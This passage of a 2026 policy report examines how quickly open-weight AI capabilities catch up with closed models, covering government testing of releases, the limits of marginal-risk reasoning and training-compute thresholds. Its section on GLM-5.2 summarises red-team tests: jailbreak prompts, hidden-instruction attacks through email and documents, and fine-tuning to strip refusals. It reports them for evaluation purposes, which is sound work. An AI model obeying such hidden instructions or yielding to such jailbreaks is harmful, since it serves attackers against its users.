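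| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

With the cuts, the released model failed 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the version without them. It also performed worse than a rival model that people could already download.

Even with the cuts, the score rose by almost 48 points over Kimi K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without them. Moonshot released K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart. At that pace, the 9.5 points it gave up equal about 16 days of progress, or about 27 days on item response theory's curve, which treats points near the top of a test as harder to gain. By this rough calculation, the cuts set Moonshot back two to four weeks.

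The most likely reason is that hacking and programming share most of their skills. A model that can find an error in a large program, test a fix and finish a long task has much of what it needs to exploit a security flaw. Moonshot could remove examples of attacks, but it couldn't remove the coding because it was selling the model as a rival to Claude Opus 5.5 in that area.

Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" is also easy to meet if that frontier includes closed models. An open-weight model that trails them by months never extends it, even if it is far more capable than anything people could download before. If the aim was to stay within what open-weight models could already do, Moonshot met it on its own test, where DeepSeek's model scored higher, but not on AISI's networks, where no open-weight model had done so well before.

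A developer can therefore weaken a model in a particular field and give up a few weeks of progress there. It can also delay publishing the weights, as Moonshot did when it sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days first, much as Z.ai had done with GLM-5.3. Neither step restricts other developers, and someone with the weights could train the missing material back in.

A rule that applied to all the leading developers would change that calculation. In October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools for finding flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced its model. If the final rules counted publishing weights as an export, they could cover the companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models. They would also have to distinguish hacking tools from models that are very good at programming, which Moonshot's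 results suggest is hard.

### Biology

AISI cautions against using its hacking figures to draw conclusions about other abilities. Barry's estimate also covers hacking, and the general indexes don't report dangerous biology separately. So none of these 2026 estimates gives a lag for biology.

An older result offers a partial comparison. OpenAI ran worst-case tests on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, because people who download a model can tamper with it. According to Zhang, one test covered practical laboratory know-how and diagnosing failed experiments in areas relevant to biological weapons. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well.

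On that test, open-weight models had almost caught up by the summer of 2025. In AISI's internal tests at about the same time, they were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking. Perhaps biological knowledge spreads faster than hacking skill. A model can learn much of the biology from text, whereas hacking takes long practice at tasks with many steps.

The test may also have been too easy to show differences between the models. The best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score. A written test also measures only how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, not how well it can guide an inexperienced person through that work.

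OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to what was available, and the company released it. The result for the Chinese models helps explain why that was defensible. The marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, was probably small because anyone could already download two models that did about as well on the test.

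Since then it has become harder to show that closed models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. Measuring a lag requires knowing when a model first became dangerous, and this kind of finding shows only that the tests could no longer prove the model safe. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons the same month that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

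Researchers could still measure a lag on a narrower question by giving the same hard test of laboratory problem-solving to every leading model, closed and open-weight, and repeating it after each release. Developers and evaluators already use automated tests, experts who try to get harmful help from a model, and trials that compare people working with and without one. The automated tests are the easiest to repeat every few months. The trials come closest to testing what people fear, but recruiting volunteers for each new model takes time, and a better model may be available to download before a trial ends.

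Filtering training data, which the *International AI Safety Report* found harder to undo than safeguards added later, might work better for biology than it did for Moonshot. Few customers need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas leaving out most of programming would ruin the product. Filtering is harder in ordinary medicine and virology, where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap and a careless filter would make the model worse for doctors. A user could also give a filtered model the missing information, and the model could still reason about it.

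If dangerous biological ability spreads as fast as general ability, models that anyone can download reached the level of Opus 4.6 some time between the spring and late summer of 2026. This is a guess based on a lag of three to six months, and the hacking figures show that a particular ability can take months longer to spread than the average. Still, planning around that guess would be more cautious for a health ministry than waiting for a published estimate.

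## What does testing each release catch, and what does it miss?

Few governments or companies plan around how long AI capabilities take to spread. Most test one model at a time to decide what to do with it. These tests provide evidence about a particular model, which the speed of spread can't, and in 2026 they showed that at least one developer had overstated how good its model was. They help much less when the developer is in a country whose companies don't have to take part, or when the danger builds up over several releases.

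### Who tests a model, and when

The developer usually tests first, under its own safety framework. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before customers can use it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company followed its safety framework. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its framework, though Meta had never promised in the framework to publish one. The French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

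Government institutes are the second line of testing, and they depend on developers' help to test closed models. CAISI, for example, measured the abilities of versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. It doesn't need developers' help with open-weight models because its staff can download them. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, AISI, can forbid a release, so a bad result matters only if the developer, its customers or other officials act on it.

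The European Union comes closest to a legal duty. Its AI Act sets obligations for developers of general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting them. The heaviest obligations fall on models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and publishing the weights doesn't remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these duties as evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's role once its changes significantly alter the model's capabilities or risk. The Code also accounts for how little developers can see after publishing weights. According to Özcan and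 colleagues, it steers them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on their models.

US President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government can get access to certain models within the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese news agency's account of American reporting. On 4 August the White House showed company staff the framework that puts the order into practice. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said that it concerns hacking ability and leaves out open-weight models. The government tests closed American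 models with "state of the art" hacking ability if their developers agree. Xinhua adds that companies and officials may disagree about which models qualify, and that an exempt open-weight model could still face a review later if its abilities jumped.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and the right asked for its release, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Most of the developers the framework exempts therefore couldn't read the exemption.

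### GLM-5.2 under test

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers most of what anyone can learn by testing one model. The results on individual tests are more informative than the overall matches with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
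| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The four models score about the same on the science and mathematics tests but differ more on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a working program in a different programming language. Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 for PortBench because its tasks are secret. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Buyers who relied on Z.ai's own figures would have expected a better model than they got.

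CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. Nothing in those tasks sounds criminal, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when a request isn't framed as openly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

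The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The better a closed model's safeguards are, the less outside testers can learn about its abilities, unless the developer gives them access to a version without those safeguards.

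CAISI also tested whether attackers could control GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in a message, calendar event or document, which is a risk for ordinary businesses that let a model read their email and act on it. None of 31 published attacks got GLM-5.2 to carry out the attacker's task. When CAISI's automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

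All of these results describe the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI didn't test a copy with the refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse because they measure only what someone can get by prompting. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend that testers act as a capable attacker would, training the model on harmful material or editing its weights, and then measure what the altered model can do. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

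Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would not have helped an attacker write exploits, because the model refused none of those tasks. Extra training in hacking might have raised its 21.4% score, but CAISI's assessment doesn't show by how much. An estimate of that increase would have been more useful than the score itself to anyone deciding whether to publish the weights.

### What a test can change after the weights are out

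CAISI published its assessment after that decision had been made. The cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished this version at least 31 days after the release. By then Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.

People who use the model can still act on the findings. A bank choosing a model to handle its email can compare the hijacking results. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers learns that it should add a filter. At about the time of SaferAI's test, Mistral released one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a filter catches careless employees and malicious customers, but an attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.2 will leave it off.

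The findings may also influence the next release. Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 more carefully in August, citing its dual-use risks and publishing the weights last. In November it co-wrote a framework for releases of this kind. Bad publicity over GLM-5.2 may have contributed to this caution, but GLM-5.3's much greater hacking ability is reason enough for it, and nobody has shown that any test changed Z.ai's decisions.

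Assessments also go out of date quickly. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 on 23 November, three models in just over five months. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change. Z.ai can do that while it develops each model. An outside institute needs three or four weeks for each model and has several other Chinese developers to watch, so it will spend much of its time on models that are about to be replaced.

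Some developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights, which gives testers a short time when their results could still affect the release. The British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the weights. They found that it was far behind the strongest American models in hacking, so Moonshot had little reason to hold the weights back.

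### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Assessors usually judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the added risk compared with what people can already get. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally good one is available to download.

The comparison fails over a series of releases, because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any open-weight release that scores at most three points higher on Epoch AI's capability index than the best model people can already download. That model currently scores 150, about the level of GPT-5. Four developers then release models in turn, each two points better than the last. In the final column, every five index points count as a doubling of task length.

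| Release | Score | Best downloadable model before it | Added by this release | Added since the start | Task length compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 152 | 150 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| Second | 154 | 152 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| Third | 156 | 154 | 2 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Fourth | 158 | 156 | 2 | 8 | 3 times |

All four releases pass, but together they add eight points, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and downloadable models can now finish tasks three times as long as before. A developer who had gone from 150 to 158 in one release would have exceeded the limit by five points. The public ends up with the same model either way, so the rule mainly penalizes the developer for making the whole gain in one release.

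In early 2026, Epoch AI's scores rose by 1.7 points from Kimi K2.5 to GLM-5.1 and by another 1.7 from GLM-5.1 to Kimi K2.6. Each increase was well within a three-point limit, but the total of 3.4 points in 83 days exceeded it.

A regulator could stop the drift by freezing the baseline. If every release had to stay within, say, five points of what people could download on a fixed date, the third model in the table would fail. But its developer could fairly object that the model added no more than either of the first two. The freeze would also achieve little if a company outside the regulator's reach published a model at 158, because the regulator would then be banning capabilities that were already public. A frozen baseline works only if most of the developers near the top must comply with it.

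Tse and colleagues suggest a different limit. They ask who could get the model, where people will run it and what it enables, then compare the answers with what society can withstand, which depends on things like network security and whether companies that sell DNA check their orders. Under this approach, only better defences, and not another developer's release, make the next release more acceptable.

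However, they leave room for the old problem to return. They warn that small increases in risk compound over successive releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has "shifted the appropriate threshold for release". They don't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. One company could lower it because it thinks the world has become more dangerous, while another could raise it because it thinks dangerous models are already available. Each company also reviews only its own decisions, so no one is responsible for the total risk.

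### When a rival goes first

Some companies have written marginal risk into their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and keep its safeguards on the more protective side. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed overall and press the US government to regulate. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

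The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards lose a company customers and money, and achieve little once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Other companies were soon hosting GLM-5.2, so an attacker could use it without running a server.

One objection is that if several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them, and each company that relaxes its own gives the others a new reason to follow.

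Two models with equal scores also don't carry equal risk. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said of GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on SaferAI's tests and refused nothing. Closed models are vulnerable too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can at least fix them.

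For the first few months after a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, no open-weight model matches it, so its developer cannot cite one to justify weaker safeguards under these clauses. After that, a company that applied its clause literally could start relaxing the protections on what had been its best model. The faster open-weight developers catch up, the sooner it could do so.

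### A framework written for open weights

Rules that apply at release still have strong advantages, because one identifiable company controls the model until its weights are public. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai itself, published the most complete attempt to use that moment.

They cover only open-weight models whose risky abilities approach or match the frontier. Such a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans. The developer also can't assume that tampering will be too difficult. Ordinary users can copy published jailbreaks, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, and professional teams can rework it thoroughly. A few actors have resources comparable to the developer's. Once anyone in the more capable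 groups removes the safeguards and posts the result, ordinary users can download it.

The developer should filter dangerous material out of the training data and test the most dangerous version that others could make from the weights. The test results put the model in one of three zones. The developer can fully release a green model if likely modifications of it are also acceptable. For a yellow model, the developer should consider a slower or narrower release, perhaps to vetted researchers or through its own service. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is their example of how to do this.

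None of this would be possible after a model's weights are published. Tse and colleagues say that if the model is found to belong in the red zone after that, everyone else has to respond.

The weakness is that the company assesses its own model, and the framework is voluntary. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all the factors together rather than testing each one separately, and they give no score at which a yellow model turns red. Companion guidelines describe the red lines for each danger, but the developer decides how much extra margin to leave for open weights.

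A second problem is the comparison used to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. Under this comparison, models that beat the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while models level with it need standard tests and models well below it need only light measures. But open-weight models nearly always trail the closed frontier, so they would almost never get the strictest treatment. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in June, but CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable model people could download. The comparison with other downloadable models matters more to someone worried about what a released model adds. Comparing each release with the best downloadable model would put GLM-5.2 in the strictest group, though that baseline would then rise gradually, as the four releases show. A developer could avoid both problems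 by testing a model strictly whenever either comparison calls for it, but more models would then need strict testing.

### Developers out of reach

A framework by a Chinese developer matters because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The White House framework covers none of them, and it depends on companies wanting the US government's good opinion. "China doesn't care about that," a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Even an American framework that covered open weights would have left out Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba unless they had volunteered.

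European law goes further on paper, since the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The EU could fine a Chinese developer or order its model off that market, but it couldn't delete existing copies, and a company with few European sales might not care much about the fine.

Chinese authorities could regulate all of these developers. But China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, quoted in The Next Web. That may be changing. A national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules and prohibited uses, and the draft export ban on malware tools is another possible sign of a shift.

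Another option is to use access to the US market as leverage. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone can sell it in the United States. Cloud companies and business customers would have to comply, so developers who want to sell to them would have an incentive to pass. But the weights would still be on the internet, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban on downloadable models as nearly impossible to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A condition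 on sales would therefore protect ordinary businesses from a badly secured model but wouldn't stop criminals from downloading it.

### What Washington did in 2026

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four earlier attempts by American officials to restrict Chinese AI, all in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut them off from American business unless they had a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies discussed a public warning, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four.

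Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites The New York Times. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration still defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

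Companies on both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and pushed for restrictions, citing national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly defended open models, and the company started an alliance to build open security tools, which began with a few members and later passed 230. OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights while reportedly lobbying for limits on Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

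The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* noted that Kimi K3 was still far behind Western models on hacking tests, which weakened the security argument at the time. Less than four months later, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5. A government that bases its open-weights policy on tests of the latest model has to be ready to reconsider it two or three times a year.

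*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was working on narrower bills. One, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with models that others had derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither measure had become law, and neither would restrict what people can download.

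The measures that have affected Chinese developers most have little to do with testing releases. Anthropic says new defences against distillation cut the amount of Claude's reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad.

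According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better protection against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from anonymous sources and describe plans. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month by building on an older model with 750 billion parameters.

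If the estimates hold, limits on computing power will delay the next Chinese models by far more than the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. But these limits don't improve the safeguards of the models that are still released.

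## Do training-compute thresholds keep up with the spread?

Regulators can't test every model, so a law needs a quick way to decide which ones deserve attention. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York all chose the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. But the computation needed for a given ability shrinks every year.

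### What the lines trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on testing, incident-reporting and security duties. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing such risks.

A model below the compute threshold can still fall under these duties. The Commission may designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It weighs the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it.

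Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts all the computation a developer uses to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model wrote). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the changes take more than a third of the original training computation.

Developers of open-source models below the compute threshold don't have to supply the technical documentation required of other developers, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if the model counts as a systemic risk.

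California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data. It doesn't exempt open-weight models, let developers rebut the classification or let the state designate a model below the threshold.

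New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold, requires similar disclosures, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model.

### Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4

Epoch AI published a table with its May 2026 estimate of the lag that includes training-compute estimates for some models. The five below show how poorly compute thresholds can sort models by ability.

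| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Above EU line | Above US lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | Yes | No |
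| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the training compute, and it falls below every threshold. GPT-4 used 3.6 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower, yet the EU's presumption covers a model like GPT-4 but not one like Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scored highest of the five models but fell below the US thresholds.

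The scores of Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 are too close to rank, with confidence intervals of 144.4 to 154.3 and 145.1 to 154.6.

The compute figures are less certain. Most closed developers keep them secret, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative" and the other three "Likely". Kimi K2.5 would be above the EU threshold if its true figure were only 1.7 times higher, and Grok 4 would fall below the American thresholds if its estimate were more than five times too high. But for the two models to have used equal compute, Grok 4's estimate would have to be about nine times too high and Kimi K2.5's nine times too low.

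The comparison with Grok 4 also exaggerates the usual gap in training compute. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months apart, and algorithms improving sixfold a year would account for a factor of about 2.7. The remaining factor of 32 must come from differences between the two companies, help such as distillation, tuning to benchmarks, or errors in the estimates. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5, which scored a little higher.

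Kimi K2.5 wasn't an exception among open-weight models, though. Epoch AI has training-compute estimates for eight released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI. All eight fall between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line, and their scores range from 140.8 to 148.2. Newer models may have crossed the line, but the May table had no compute estimate for GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6.

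### How a fixed line decays

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can do something worrying. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need in later years, using the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated and the slower threefold gain that Epoch AI has also published.

| Years after the law | Computation needed, threefold gain | Computation needed, sixfold gain |
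|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes 10^25 after about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). At the threefold rate, the same drop takes about 25 months. Lowering the American threshold to the EU's level would therefore offset one or two years of efficiency gains.

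Legislation is slow by comparison. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In those 20 months, the computation needed to match a given model would have fallen about 20-fold at the faster rate and sixfold at the slower one.

Models below a compute threshold can match those above it much sooner than this arithmetic implies, because the next company to build an equally good model may be more efficient than the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates was above the EU threshold, came out on 24 February 2025. On 28 May, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored 0.2 points higher with about an eighth of the computation. At the sixfold yearly rate, an eightfold saving would have taken 14 months instead of three. The two scores are effectively tied, so the exact date means little, but within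 a few months a downloadable model that the EU's presumption didn't cover had the same level of general ability.

### Too many models above the line

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because companies keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

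Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted differently but found similar growth. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection depends on investment, falling to 61 if spending on the largest computing clusters levels off and rising to 528 if AI booms.

Those counts leave out versions built by further training on the same base, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. A law that treats each version separately would cover more models. Epoch AI also counts only notable models, such as those that many researchers cite or that set a record. Many laws, however, apply only to models offered in their territory, which narrows their scope.

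Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would counter its decay, but far more models would then exceed it. If the EU had lowered its threshold sixfold a year since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. Most of them would be no more capable than models anyone could download two years ago, and a regulator would have to process them all to catch the few that matter.

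Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable but misses more models like Kimi K2.5. No single threshold avoids both problems, because a developer's efficiency matters as much as the computation it uses.

### Lines that move with the frontier

Some proposals set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and the burden would stay on the companies with the most money.

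A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run rises as runs grow, while the compute needed for a given ability falls. The ability therefore drops below this threshold sooner than it would drop below a fixed one. Epoch AI's main projection has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, an ability that first appears in the largest run would need less than a tenth of the compute of the then-largest run after about eight months. It would take about 15 months to drop below a threshold fixed at a tenth of the original run.

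This is deliberate. Someone who draws a relative line assumes that the danger lies in new abilities, and that society has adapted to an ability by the time cheaper models have it. That is reasonable for essay writing, but it fails for hacking if hospitals and water companies haven't fixed their systems by the time a downloadable model has the ability, which is about when a relative line stops applying.

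### Is a first filter good enough?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter that regulators can use to find models that deserve a closer look. They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to decide on safeguards only after testing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats thresholds as a trigger for further scrutiny.

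Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds on practical grounds. Training compute is easy to measure, known early and hard to fake, since using less of it generally produces a weaker model. Thresholds also spare small developers, who can't afford training runs that large. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but no one can run them until the model exists.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed this in 2024. She argued that the link between computation and risk was weak and changing fast, and that the thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her account lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They expected algorithmic progress to weaken the link gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

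The models of 2025 and 2026 support Hooker on how quickly compute thresholds go out of date. A sixfold yearly gain is gradual in that it doesn't come in one jump, but it makes a threshold obsolete faster than a legislature can usually amend it.

The filter defence answers the GPT-4 problem but not the Kimi K2.5 problem. If a weak model crosses the line, its developer can test it and use the EU's rebuttal procedure to show that it's weak, so the mistake only creates some paperwork. But a model that stays below the line never gets the closer look. A first filter therefore needs to err on the side of catching too many models, and the current lines miss some of the most capable downloadable ones.

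The EU can correct such a miss by designating the model, while California has to amend its law. But the Commission needs evidence about that model to justify a designation, usually after its release, so it ends up judging releases one by one with the same delays as any other tester.

### Computation that the count misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and they knew of hardly any model where it added more than about 14%. They noted that the later stages could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation would, but thought that repeated measurement was impractical.

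Their advice is now outdated because developers use far more compute in the later stages. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99% of the total. Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning for reasoning have since grown, and rules often leave them out. The EU was probably right to count all of this compute.

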